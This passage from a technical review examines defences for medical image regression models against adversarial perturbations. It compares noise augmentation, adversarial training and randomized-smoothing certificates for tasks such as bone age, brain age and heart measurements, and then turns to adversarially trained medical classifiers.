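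Jittering can also erase weakly measured detail. At larger budgets, the jittered networks produced smoother images than the adversarially trained ones, most noticeably when the task was sharpening. The team measured error over whole images, so the effect on lesions is unknown.

Training a network to remove noise took 3.0 GPU hours with jittering and 9.7 with adversarial training. But the noise level used in jittering matters a lot, and the team chose it by training networks at many levels and attacking each one on validation images. Trying four levels would take longer than one adversarial run, though the same four networks could be reused for every attack budget.

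Training on noiseless data may make a network especially fragile. Genzel's team reported in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that the error of a network trained this way rose sharply in one experiment at about 15% adversarial noise. A U-Net for CT-type measurements was also clearly more robust when its training data contained noise. Real scans always contain some noise, so Krainovic and colleagues infer that training on them already provides a little protection. An experiment on noiseless simulated scans could therefore exaggerate how fragile a hospital's network would be.

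### Why noise failed on the spinal discs

In the spinal disc trial, training with random noise gave no protection against an attack of the same amplitude. The two studies differ in the model's output, the norm of the attack and how the researchers chose the noise level.

I think the output explains most of it, because it determines how many directions the noise can usefully cover.

A noise-removal network passes on thousands of independent components of its input about equally. If there are 10,000 components, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts the output by about 1 in L2 norm, as much as an L2 attack of size 1. A model with a single output responds to only one direction in the input, so the same noise shifts its output by about 0.01.

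The disc network returns 352 coordinates, but its training outlines varied in at most ten main patterns, so it probably responds strongly in only a few directions. The noise in that trial had a standard deviation of about 0.04. An L-infinity attack of 0.07 on a 128 × 128 crop can reach an L2 size of 9. For a linear model with one output and equal weights, noise would need a standard deviation of 9 per pixel to match the attack's squared penalty, which is nine times the range from black to white. With ten equally sensitive directions, the standard deviation would still have to be nearly three times that range. This is a rough calculation for a network that isn't linear, but it suggests that no usable noise level would have protected the contour.

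Noise training also failed to protect the same network's segmentation, which labels 16,384 pixels, so a large output isn't enough by itself. Protection seems to depend on whether the sensitivity is spread evenly, as in noise removal, or concentrated in a few directions that an attacker can find. That would also fit the gap that remained in MRI reconstruction.

The attack norm may contribute. Noise training, like L2 adversarial training, favours whichever of the two linear age models spreads its weight over more pixels, but that model is no safer against an L-infinity attack. Krainovic and colleagues cite a study by Gandikota's team in which a sharpening network trained at constant noise levels remained sensitive to L-infinity attacks. But jittering falls short in sharpening even under L2 attacks, so that study can't show whether the norm was responsible. Training the disc network at several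 noise levels and attacking it under both norms would help settle the question.

### Brain age in noisy scans

Noise in a finished MRI scan is not quite Gaussian. The scanner records two components of the signal, each with Gaussian noise $n_1$ or $n_2$, and a magnitude image shows their combined size. A true brightness $a$ appears as

$$\sqrt{(a+n_1)^2+n_2^2}.$$

Rician noise, which occurs in magnitude MRI images, brightens dark regions because pixel values can't be negative. Where the true signal is zero, the average pixel value is 1.25 times the standard deviation of the noise. Where the signal is twice that standard deviation, the average is about 14% too high, and at ten times, it is only 0.5% too high. Gaussian noise is therefore a good substitute in bright tissue, but training with it doesn't expose a model to the upward shift in dark tissue.

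Kolbeinsson, Kossaifi and colleagues (2019), in *Tensor Dropout for Robust Learning*, tested brain age models on scans with added Gaussian noise. They trained the models on 11,500 scans from the UK Biobank and tested them on 3,800. Their defence randomises the model instead of altering the training images. They write the weights of the final layer as a sum of simple components (82 in the most accurate version) and drop some at random during training. They proved that this amounts to adding a penalty to the loss, much as input noise does.

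The average error on clean scans fell from 2.96 years for a standard network to 2.58 years. Much of that gain may come from the new layer rather than the randomness, since one version of the layer had an error of 2.70 years without random dropping and 2.65 years with it.

As the noise increased, the network with tensor dropout stayed more accurate than the same design without it. Once the variance of the signal was less than ten times that of the noise, the standard network did worse than guessing the average age, which gives an error of 7.9 years. At that point the noise's standard deviation is about a third of the signal's, so these are poor scans. The team tried adversarial attacks only on image classifiers, so their results don't show whether the brain age model would resist one.

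### When the target has to change too

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after being shifted, rotated or enlarged, so researchers can usually keep the original label when training a classifier. But with a regression model, altering the image may change the correct output.

| Change to the image | Bone age | Landmark position | Heart chamber area | Regional wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
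| Shift | Same | Shifts with the image | Same | Same |
| Rotation | Same | Rotates with the image | Same | May move to another region |
| 10% enlargement | Same | Scales with the image | 21% larger | 10% larger |
| Brightness | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Rotating an image by an angle $\theta$ about its centre $c$ moves a landmark at $p$ to $c + R_\theta(p-c)$, where $R_\theta$ is the rotation matrix. A landmark 80 mm from the centre moves 7 mm when the image turns by 5 degrees. If the label kept the old coordinates, the network would learn an error several times larger than the 1 to 2 mm error of good landmark models.

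Rotating an image can complicate its wall thickness labels. Cardiologists divide the ring of muscle around the left ventricle into six regions of about 60 degrees each. If the labels refer to positions in the image, a 60-degree rotation moves each thickness to the neighbouring region, and the trainer can shift the six labels by one. After a 20-degree rotation, each position contains parts of two old regions, so someone has to measure the thickness again from the outlines. If the labels follow the anatomy, and the structures that define the regions remain visible, the labels stay the same.

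The enlargement figures apply only if the stated pixel size stays the same. If the software corrects the pixel size, the measurements in millimetres don't change. For bone age, enlargement doesn't change the label, but it removes hand size as a clue to how old the child is.

Changing the brightness is harmless for most of these targets, but brightness can be the signal itself when the model measures density. Dense bone absorbs more X-rays and looks brighter. Varying the brightness while keeping the same density label teaches the model to ignore absolute brightness and rely on texture, shape and contrast with nearby tissue. This may be sensible for ordinary X-rays, since exposure and processing also affect brightness. In a calibrated CT scan, however, each value has a physical meaning, so the model would learn to ignore the measurement itself.

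*XAttn-BMD* (2025) took this risk with a model that estimates the bone density of the femoral neck, the part of the thigh bone just below the hip joint, from X-rays. Training included random changes in brightness and contrast, geometric changes and Gaussian noise. The test used 20 altered versions of each image, made with similar changes, and performance fell only slightly. However, the plot of the results averages the 20 predictions for each image, whereas a doctor normally has only one image. If the errors were independent, averaging would shrink their random part by a factor of about 4.5.

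### Measurements of the left ventricle

*Steerable Pyramid Transform Enables Robust Left Ventricle Quantification*, by Zhu, Ma and Xue, contains the broadest set of tests on a medical regression model. The data are 2,900 MRI slices from 145 patients, with 20 slices from each patient's heartbeat. The model predicts eleven measurements per slice: two areas, three diameters and six wall thicknesses.

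The team measured robustness as a ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{mean absolute error on perturbed images}}{\text{mean absolute error on clean images}},$$

so a value near 1 means that the perturbation did little harm. The ratio puts areas and thicknesses on a common scale, but it rewards a high clean error. Suppose two models both have an error of 2.66 mm on perturbed images. If their clean errors are 1.33 and 1.52 mm, their ratios are 2 and 1.75, and the less accurate model looks more robust. Those are the actual clean errors for wall thickness of the best competing method and of the team's own model.

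The perturbations were shifts of up to 8 pixels in an 80 × 80 image, rotations of up to 30 degrees, Gaussian and Rician noise, random black or white pixels, blur, JPEG compression and PGD. The team chose the rotation range to suit the six wall regions and left out more complex distortions that might change the correct answer. But 30 degrees is half a region, so part of the error at the largest rotations may come from labels that no longer match the image.

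The defence is a steerable pyramid, a set of filters from the 1990s that splits an image into coarse and fine detail at several orientations. The three orientations used here, 30, 90 and 150 degrees, match the directions of the diameters and wall thicknesses. Because the filters are fixed, training can't tune them to faint patterns that happen to predict the label. The method also discards the finest detail, which people barely use and attacks often exploit. A convolutional network processes the filtered images, and then an LSTM, a network that carries information from one slice to the next, tracks them through the heartbeat.

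The full model was much more robust to shifts than earlier methods and did especially well under Gaussian and Rician noise, although its training images contained neither. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues trained simpler versions that process one slice at a time. A plain network trained on shifted, rotated and contrast-adjusted images beat every pyramid version under shifts and rotations, both of which were in its training images. The pyramid versions did better under noise, blur and compression. This comparison doesn't test noise augmentation, because no version was trained on noisy images.

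All the single-slice versions were vulnerable to PGD, while the full model was fairly resistant to 50 steps but deteriorated at 100. The team attributed this resistance to the combination of the pyramid and the LSTM. But the full model also trained on altered images and had an extra loss term that modelled how the measurements relate to one another, and the simpler pyramid versions had neither. None of the simpler versions had an LSTM without a pyramid. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of these differences, or which combination of them, produced the resistance.

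The attack had no limit on the total perturbation. Its strength depended on the number of steps and their size, which ranged from 1/255 to 48/255. Six of the largest steps can take a pixel from black to white, so 50 of them should defeat almost any model that uses its input. If the full model withstood those, the attack probably wasn't getting useful gradients through the LSTM. Zhu and colleagues took the deterioration at 100 steps as a sign that the model's robustness wasn't merely due to gradient masking, but this is weak evidence when the attack has no limit. An attack with restarts and a fixed perturbation limit would be a better test.

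### Stress tests of bone age models

Rotating, flipping or brightening a hand X-ray doesn't change the child's bone age, so any change in the prediction is an error. This makes bone age an easy case for training on altered images, but limited searches found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that compared bone age models trained with and without them.

*Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) describes networks trained on images altered by rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts, sharpening, and changes of scale, brightness and contrast. The software first crops each X-ray to the hand and resizes it, which removes most of the information about the hand's size. If the heart results carry over to hand X-rays, such a model should cope with a slightly tilted hand but not necessarily with an X-ray turned on its side.

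*Iterations on a Classic* (2024), a conference abstract, reports an average error of 5.6 months on validation images altered by the same procedure as the training images, compared with 6.8 months for the winner of the RSNA challenge. The best entry's error on the challenge's test set was 4.2 months, so the 6.8 presumably comes from other images, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test also shows only that the model handles the kinds of alteration it was trained on.

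The University of Maryland's test of the challenge winner is more demanding because the researchers chose the changes independently of the model's training. AuntMinnie reported that they inverted the pixels, turning black into white, in addition to the rotations, flips and other changes already described. The model's near-perfect agreement with radiologists on ordinary images, a concordance of 0.991, did not reveal its errors on altered ones. Developers could add all of these changes to the training images without adjusting any labels, and reserve a few other kinds of change for the test.

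## Averaging over noisy copies, and the guarantees it gives

A test of an adversarially trained model covers only the attacks tried, and a stronger attack may do more damage. Randomized smoothing can limit the damage from every perturbation up to a certain size. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each copy and combines the answers. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the combined answer much, and a theorem bounds the change.

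### A vote that a perturbation can't overturn

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for classifiers. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and returns the class that the original classifier picks most often. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier picks "abnormal" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

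$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

The proof covers every classifier with the same share $p$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. That share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $R$. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for any architecture. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its vote just beyond $R$.

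More noise gives larger certified radii but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier was right for 67% of images, and for 49% it was guaranteed to stay right under any perturbation with an L2 norm up to 0.5. The best noise level for certifying a radius of 3 was $\sigma = 1.0$, at which the classifier was right for 44% of images and guaranteed to stay right within that radius for 12%.

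### From a fixed class to an interval

A perturbation can shift the shares of a vote without changing the winner, but almost any change to the image moves a smoothed age prediction slightly, perhaps by a fraction of a day. A certificate for regression therefore has to give an interval that contains the prediction under every permitted perturbation.

The obvious way to combine noisy predictions is to take their mean, $g(x) = \mathbb{E}f(x+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the noise. Suppose the model's output always lies between $l$ and $u$, with midpoint $m$. The slope of $g$ in the direction of a unit vector $v$ is

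$$v\cdot\nabla g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\eta)-m)\,(v\cdot\eta)\right].$$

The output is never more than $(u-l)/2$ from the midpoint, and the average size of $v\cdot\eta$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The slope is therefore at most

$$\frac{u-l}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For an age model with outputs between 0 and 100 years and an L2 budget $D = \sigma/2$, the mean can move by up to 20 years. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly tighter bound that depends on where the mean lies in the range. For a mean of 60 years, it gives an interval from 40 to 77 years.

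This guarantee is correct but useless, because it depends on the range of possible outputs and hardly at all on how the model behaves on the particular scan. A model whose noisy predictions all fell within a year of 60 would get the same interval as one whose predictions had the same mean but were scattered from 20 to 100.

Chiang and colleagues solved this by taking the median. For any threshold $t$, "is the predicted age at most $t$?" is a question with two answers, so the argument for classifiers applies. If a share $q$ of the noisy predictions is at most $t$ for the clean image, the share for an image perturbed by $D$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - D/\sigma)$. When $q$ is at least $\Phi(D/\sigma)$, this share is at least one half, and the perturbed median is at most $t$ too. The same reasoning gives a lower limit. Every permitted perturbation therefore leaves the median between two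 percentiles of the noisy predictions for the clean image:

$$\Phi(-D/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(D/\sigma).$$

If $D$ is half of $\sigma$, 30.9% of the noisy predictions lie below the lower limit and 69.1% below the upper one. For noisy age predictions that follow a bell curve centred on 60 years with a standard deviation of 4, these limits are 58 and 62 years, before any allowance for sampling error. If $D$ is twice $\sigma$, they widen to 52 and 68 years. A few extreme predictions barely affect the limits, which can be computed without specifying a range of possible outputs.

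For a linear model, the interval can't be any narrower. The noisy predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|$, so the interval is the clean prediction plus or minus $D\|w\|$, and the best attack can shift the prediction by exactly that much. Smoothing doesn't make a linear model more robust, because the median of the noisy predictions equals the clean prediction. Smoothing can only help a network whose predictions change irregularly between similar images.

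### Sampling error, and models with several outputs

Nobody can calculate a network's exact percentiles, so Chiang and colleagues sort a sample of noisy predictions and choose limits slightly further out. They use the binomial distribution to work out how much further, so that the chance of an error stays below a chosen level. In the age example, allowing a 0.1% chance of error at each end gives about 57.8 to 62.2 years with 10,000 noisy copies, 57.5 to 62.5 with 1,000 and 56 to 64 with 100.

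Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, also found that this extra margin shrinks as the number of copies grows. They trained a second network to choose a noise level for each image before a classifier votes. An attacker could manipulate the noise level this network chooses, so they protected it with median smoothing.

Chiang and colleagues applied their method to object detectors, which return the corner coordinates of a box around each object. They calculated limits for each coordinate and checked the 16 boxes that combine these limits to find the one that overlaps least with the true box. A detector returns its boxes in no fixed order and may miss an object in some noisy copies, so the team first had to sort the boxes into matching positions. A model for skull landmarks wouldn't have this problem, because it returns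 the same 19 points every time.

Separate limits for each coordinate can exaggerate what an attacker could do, since one perturbation may not be able to push every coordinate to its limit at once. They also need a stricter allowance for sampling error, because all 38 limits must hold simultaneously. If an orthodontist only needs the angle between some landmarks, a developer could calculate that angle for each noisy copy and certify the median angle directly.

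### Certificates that use more information

Rekavandi and colleagues proposed another approach in 2024, which Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, describe and criticise. A user first decides which predictions are acceptable, such as those within 6 years of a reference value. The software then counts the share of noisy predictions in this acceptance region. "Acceptable" and "unacceptable" act as two classes, so the classifier argument limits how far a perturbation can lower the share. If 99% of predictions are acceptable and the user insists on at least 90%, the guarantee holds up to

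$$D = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.99)-\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\right) = 1.04\,\sigma.$$

If only 85% are acceptable to begin with, there is no guarantee at all.

A refinement called $\alpha$-smoothing sorts the noisy predictions, discards a share $\alpha$ at each end and averages the rest. The result is the mean when $\alpha = 0$ and almost the median when $\alpha$ is just below one half. If few enough predictions are unacceptable, trimming removes them all, so the average must be acceptable.

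Zhang and Frank point out that counting acceptable predictions ignores how steeply the smoothed prediction changes around the image. They also object that the acceptance region is centred on the original model's prediction, although the user would receive the smoothed one. Their own method, published in July 2026, certifies the mean and uses two further measurements: the variance $C$ of the noisy predictions and the length $\gamma$ of the smoothed model's gradient. Among all functions with these values, they find the one that a perturbation of size $D$ could move furthest. It moves by

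$$D\gamma + \sqrt{C-\sigma^2\gamma^2}\,\sqrt{e^{D^2/\sigma^2}-1-D^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is what the change would be if the model were linear. The second allows for curvature and is zero for a linear model, because the slope then accounts for all the variance.

In the age example, $C$ is 16 and $D$ is half of $\sigma$. Using the variance alone gives a margin of 2.1 years, close to the median's 2. If the slope accounts for a quarter of the variance, the margin falls to 1.6 years, and if the smoothed prediction is flat around the image, it falls to 0.7. The exponential makes the method much worse for large budgets. When $D$ is twice $\sigma$, using the variance alone gives a margin of 29 years, compared with 8 for the median, and adding the slope hardly helps.

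Zhang and Frank tested a version that also uses the mean and the range of possible outputs. One model predicted the rotation angle of a handwritten MNIST digit, and the certificate had to guarantee that the predicted angle stayed within 10 degrees. Another estimated age from 64 × 64 pixel face photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. Each test used 100 images. The radii below are L2 norms on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, at the best noise level for each method.

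| Certificate | Mean radius, digits | Digits correct and certified at 0.15 | Mean radius, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and range | 0.090 | 2% | 1.65 |
| Mean, variance, range and gradient | 0.210 | 95% | 2.15 |
| $\alpha$-smoothing | 0.120 | 39% | 0.82 |

The gradient clearly helps, but even the best radius for digits averages only 0.0075 per pixel, or about 2 grey levels. The radii for faces are probably less good than they look. The best noise level was 0.75, which hides most of a photograph, and nobody had retrained the model for noisy images. A model that predicts the same age for almost every noisy photograph will have a large radius, so the radii mean little without the error of the smoothed predictions.

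The new method's guarantee is also weaker. Chiang and colleagues' limits hold with a known probability for any number of noisy copies. Zhang and Frank estimate the variance and gradient with formulas that become exact only as the number of copies grows, and they acknowledge that their certificates aren't strictly guaranteed to hold for a finite number. When they ran PGD against the smoothed digit model, it found a damaging perturbation inside the certified radius for 2 of the 100 digits. For another 18, it found none up to the search limit of 5. The perturbations it did find were on average 3.4 times the certified radius. The certified radii were therefore usually conservative, although PGD may have missed smaller perturbations.

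### Image quality and traffic

The most useful practical test of median smoothing used models that score the quality of a photograph, a regression task with a single output. In *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues smoothed five such models with 2,000 noisy copies per image. They compared the median alone with two versions that remove noise from each copy before scoring it. The table gives averages for one collection of photographs. Correlation measures how closely the models' ranking of the images matches people's ranking.

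| Method | L2 budget | Interval width (% of scale) | Correlation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median alone | 0.06 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| With a general denoiser | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| With a denoiser trained for scoring | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Median alone | 0.36 | 5.3 | 0.38 |
| With a general denoiser | 0.36 | 6.8 | 0.14 |
| With a denoiser trained for scoring | 0.36 | 4.3 | 0.09 |

The median alone gave narrower intervals than the version with a general denoiser, but its scores agreed much less with people's. Heavy noise obscures the differences between photographs, so the model gives them more similar scores. This narrows the intervals and makes the scores less informative.

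Smoothing largely stopped the attacks. At a budget of 0.36, an attack raised the undefended scores by 5% of the scale on average, but those from the best smoothed version by only 0.14%. That budget is tiny, averaging about an eighth of a grey level per value on a colour image of 512 × 384 pixels. Smoothing also multiplied the processing time by about 300, and denoisers trained on one collection of photographs did poorly on others. A hospital that changed its scanner might face the same problem.

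Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged the predictions of vehicle trajectory models over only 20 noisy copies. They measured the error under attack but did not calculate a certificate. For one model on roundabout data, an attack allowed to change the observed path by 0.25 m raised the average error from 0.12 to 4.99 m. Smoothing during both training and testing reduced the error under attack to 0.49 m but raised the error without an attack to 0.38 m.

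The abstract claims that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy on unattacked data, but this is wrong for this model. Every smoothed version had a clean error of at least 0.30 m, more than double that of the original. On the same data, the second model's clean error fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.49 m, with noise in the vehicle's steering and acceleration, but tripled with noise in its positions. The attack had done this second model little harm even without smoothing. A developer of a medical model would have to make a similar choice between types of noise, such as adding it to a finished MRI image or to the raw measurements.

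### Computing time and budgets for medical scans

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports that certification usually takes 100,000 runs of the model for each input. If a network needs 0.1 seconds for a 3D brain scan, those runs take 2.8 hours per patient on one processor. A thousand runs would take less than two minutes and, in the age example, widen the interval by only a few months at each end. The runs are independent, so they can also be split across processors.

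Voráček showed that software can often stop sampling much earlier. It checks the votes as they arrive, using confidence limits that remain valid however often it checks, and stops once the answer is clear. He demonstrated this for classifiers, but it should also work for a median if the user sets the tolerance in advance, because checking whether at least 69.1% of noisy predictions fall below 63 years also means counting votes.

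Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests of brain age models on noisy scans suggest that the loss of accuracy may be harder to avoid. Training the model on noisy scans or denoising each copy first can help. The guarantee still holds with a denoiser, because the denoiser counts as part of the model in the theorem. But a denoiser can remove a small lesion, as in diffusion purification, and the certified prediction would then be stable but based on an image without the lesion.

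A fixed L2 budget also allows less change per pixel as the number of pixels grows. A budget of 0.5 on a 128 × 128 image allows an average change of 0.004 per pixel, or one grey level. On a 3D scan with 128 slices of that size, the average falls to 0.00035, less than a tenth of a grey level.

Some attacks on medical models far exceed such budgets. Chen and colleagues' attack on spinal discs can reach an L2 norm of 9. Even if a user accepted the wide interval that comes with a budget of twice $\sigma$, the noise would need a standard deviation of 4.5, several times the range from black to white. Ma and Liang's landmark attacks, however, doubled the average error with an L2 budget of only 0.5, so a certificate of that size would cover a damaging attack.

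Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of a 256 × 256 image halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the model can tolerate twice as much noise as it could on a 128 × 128 image. This doubles the radius and leaves the average budget per pixel the same. In a 3D scan, averaging 2 × 2 × 2 blocks reduces the noise by a factor of 2.8. Averaging helps with large structures such as the heart, but not with details one or two pixels wide.

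### Stable but wrong

A certificate limits how far a prediction can move, so even a useless model can have a perfect one. A network that predicts the same bone age for every child would have an interval of zero width, and a biased brain age package could have a narrow interval around the wrong age.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about classifiers. They add that an attacked image can also receive a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show whether the image has already been attacked. In regression, the interval is still useful in that case. If the attacker changed the image by no more than $D$, the clean image lies within $D$ of the one the hospital received, so the interval computed for the received image must contain the smoothed prediction for the unseen clean image.

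Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where a successful perturbation can't be. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. In their view, the only reliable warning users get from current methods is the absence of a certificate. The equivalent in regression would be an unusually wide interval, which could prompt a radiologist to measure the scan by hand.

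Patient movement also usually falls outside the guarantee. Moving a sharp vertical edge by one pixel in a 128 × 128 image can turn 128 pixels from black to white, a change with an L2 norm of about 11. Cullen and colleagues say that ordinary norm budgets are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. If a hospital certified a bone age tool and then ran the original network to save time, the predictions it used would have no guarantee.

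### Smoothed scans and certified outlines

The closest medical work to certified regression is on segmentation, where a model labels each pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) takes a separate vote on each pixel's label. An error rate of 0.1% per pixel would still allow about 260 false guarantees in a 512 × 512 image, so the error limit for each pixel has to be stricter. The method also abstains on pixels where the vote is too close, as *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains.

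Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied this method to chest X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images. They used 100 noisy copies per image and cleaned each copy with a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs. The segmentation networks needed no retraining. The table gives the overlap with experts' outlines (the Dice coefficient) for the network that did best on chest X-rays. The certified figures exclude pixels on which the model abstained.

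| Noise level | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Large organs kept their outlines even under heavy noise, but the much smaller collarbones did not. Laousy and colleagues suggest that denoising removes fine detail. If the same happens in other images, certificates will work best for measurements like the area of the heart and worst for thin structures like its muscle wall. The largest radius in the table, spread evenly over a 512 × 512 X-ray, is a change of about a third of a grey level per pixel.

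Laousy and colleagues certified labels, but their results also imply limits on an area. If 20,000 pixels have a certified "heart" label and the model abstained on 1,000 others, the heart's predicted area must stay between 20,000 and 21,000 pixels under any permitted perturbation. A developer could also calculate the area for each noisy copy and certify the median, which would avoid the strict limits for each pixel.

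Smoothing has proved more difficult for MRI reconstruction. Under the mean certificate with $D$ at half of $\sigma$, each pixel could still move by a fifth of the range from black to white. In Alkhouri and colleagues' comparison, averaging over noisy copies recovered little of the quality lost to an attack. Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) also found in *SMUG* that smoothing the whole reconstruction process was ineffective. Working with networks of the same type as MoDL, they instead built the smoothing into the repeated steps of the reconstruction.

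Their method reconstructed images more reliably than ordinary smoothing when the measurements contained perturbations, the scanner collected a different amount of data, or the number of steps changed. The longer journal version, *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), reports similar improvements under worst-case and random noise. These improvements were observed in tests, and neither version provides a guarantee for the size of a lesion or any other measurement a doctor would take from the image.

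A limited search found no study that certifies a clinical measurement such as bone age, heart wall thickness or landmark position. Zhang and Frank name medical imaging as a reason to certify regression models, but their experiments used digits and faces. Bone age would be a sensible first test because the X-rays are two-dimensional, the output is one number, and median smoothing works with an existing network. The trial would need to report the error of the smoothed predictions and the width of the intervals, and compare both with the error of good existing models, which is a few months.

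## How the results compare with medical image classification

Researchers have tested adversarial training on medical classifiers much more often than on regression models, and sometimes with stronger attacks. They mostly agree that it makes classifiers harder to fool, but disagree about how much it lowers accuracy on clean images. Many of their tests have the same faults as the regression trials.

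### What adversarial training does for classifiers

Medical image classifiers usually lose much of their accuracy under attack, as a 2021 study of cancer imaging shows. The researchers trained separate networks to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI, and kept a third of the images for testing. The networks classified 75.4%, 76.4% and 93.6% of clean images correctly. PGD attacks lowered these figures by up to 49.8, 52.9 and 87.3 percentage points. The two classes were equally common, so the largest drops left the networks much less accurate than guessing.

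The team then retrained the networks on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Accuracy on attacked images rose by up to 42.9 points for CT, 35.7 for mammograms and 73.2 for MRI. The largest loss and the largest gain may come from different perturbation budgets, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a final accuracy. The training helped less against larger perturbations, which was also true for the outlines of spinal discs.

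Dong and colleagues compared several versions of adversarial training on photographs of the retina and of skin lesions. They tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune. It is the standard tool of the public benchmark RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The table gives percentage accuracy on two-class tasks, with an L-infinity budget of 8 grey levels for the attacks. TRADES, MART and HAT are variants of adversarial training that weigh clean and attacked images differently.

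| Training | Retina, clean | Retina, attacked | Skin, clean | Skin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 0.0 | 64.9 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial | 58.8 | 42.1 | 61.2 | 34.8 |
| TRADES | 62.1 | 25.4 | 62.3 | 18.9 |
| MART | 55.0 | 49.2 | 61.1 | 32.3 |
| HAT | 62.5 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 22.3 |

MART appears to perform best on attacked retinal images, but it classified only 55% of the clean ones correctly. With only 240 test images, that is not clearly better than chance. A classifier that gives every image the same label also keeps its accuracy under attack, just as attacks don't change the predictions of an age model that outputs 10 years for everyone.

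Two more recent studies had similar results. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared seven ways of training on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Models trained only on altered images, such as X-rays with higher contrast, handled changes in contrast better but were more vulnerable to attacks than adversarially trained models. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested models on five tasks using AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel. Ordinary models misclassified almost every attacked image, while adversarially trained ones classified 57% to 74% correctly. The images in this study were only 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than those radiologists read.

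### The cost on clean images

Mouton and colleagues also investigated why adversarial training reduces accuracy. They perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked like ordinary scans with wrong labels, because only the faint patterns added by the attack matched the labels. A second network, trained on this set, still classified 59% of clean images correctly in a nine-class tissue task, where guessing would give 11%.

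Those faint patterns therefore carry information about the diagnosis, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore them. On the tissue task, it lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images from 24.9% to 45.8%. Accuracy on degraded images improved in four of the five tasks. The experiment would be easy to repeat with bone age by perturbing each X-ray until the model predicts a random age, training a new model on these images and ages, and testing it on clean X-rays.

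The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training varies a lot between studies. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained four sizes of network on chest X-rays, and clean accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points. On retinal scans it apparently fell by up to 32 points, but four of the five clean accuracies listed for ordinary training on those scans are identical to those for skin images. Someone probably copied a row, so the 32-point figure is unreliable.

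Adversarial training sometimes doesn't reduce performance on clean chest X-rays. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that it reduced performance on ultrasound but not on X-rays. Dong and colleagues found that training with perturbations of up to 4 grey levels raised the AUC on clean X-rays, the probability that a model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, from 71.0% to 73.6%. They suggest that small perturbations act as extra training data because chest X-rays look so alike. Hand X-rays also look alike, so a bone age model might benefit in the same way.

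The best-known attempt to stop adversarial training from reducing accuracy on clean images uses separate normalisation. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean over a batch of images, divide by its standard deviation, and rescale the result with learned parameters. These means and standard deviations differ between clean and attacked images. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, therefore gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and used the same weights for both in all other layers.

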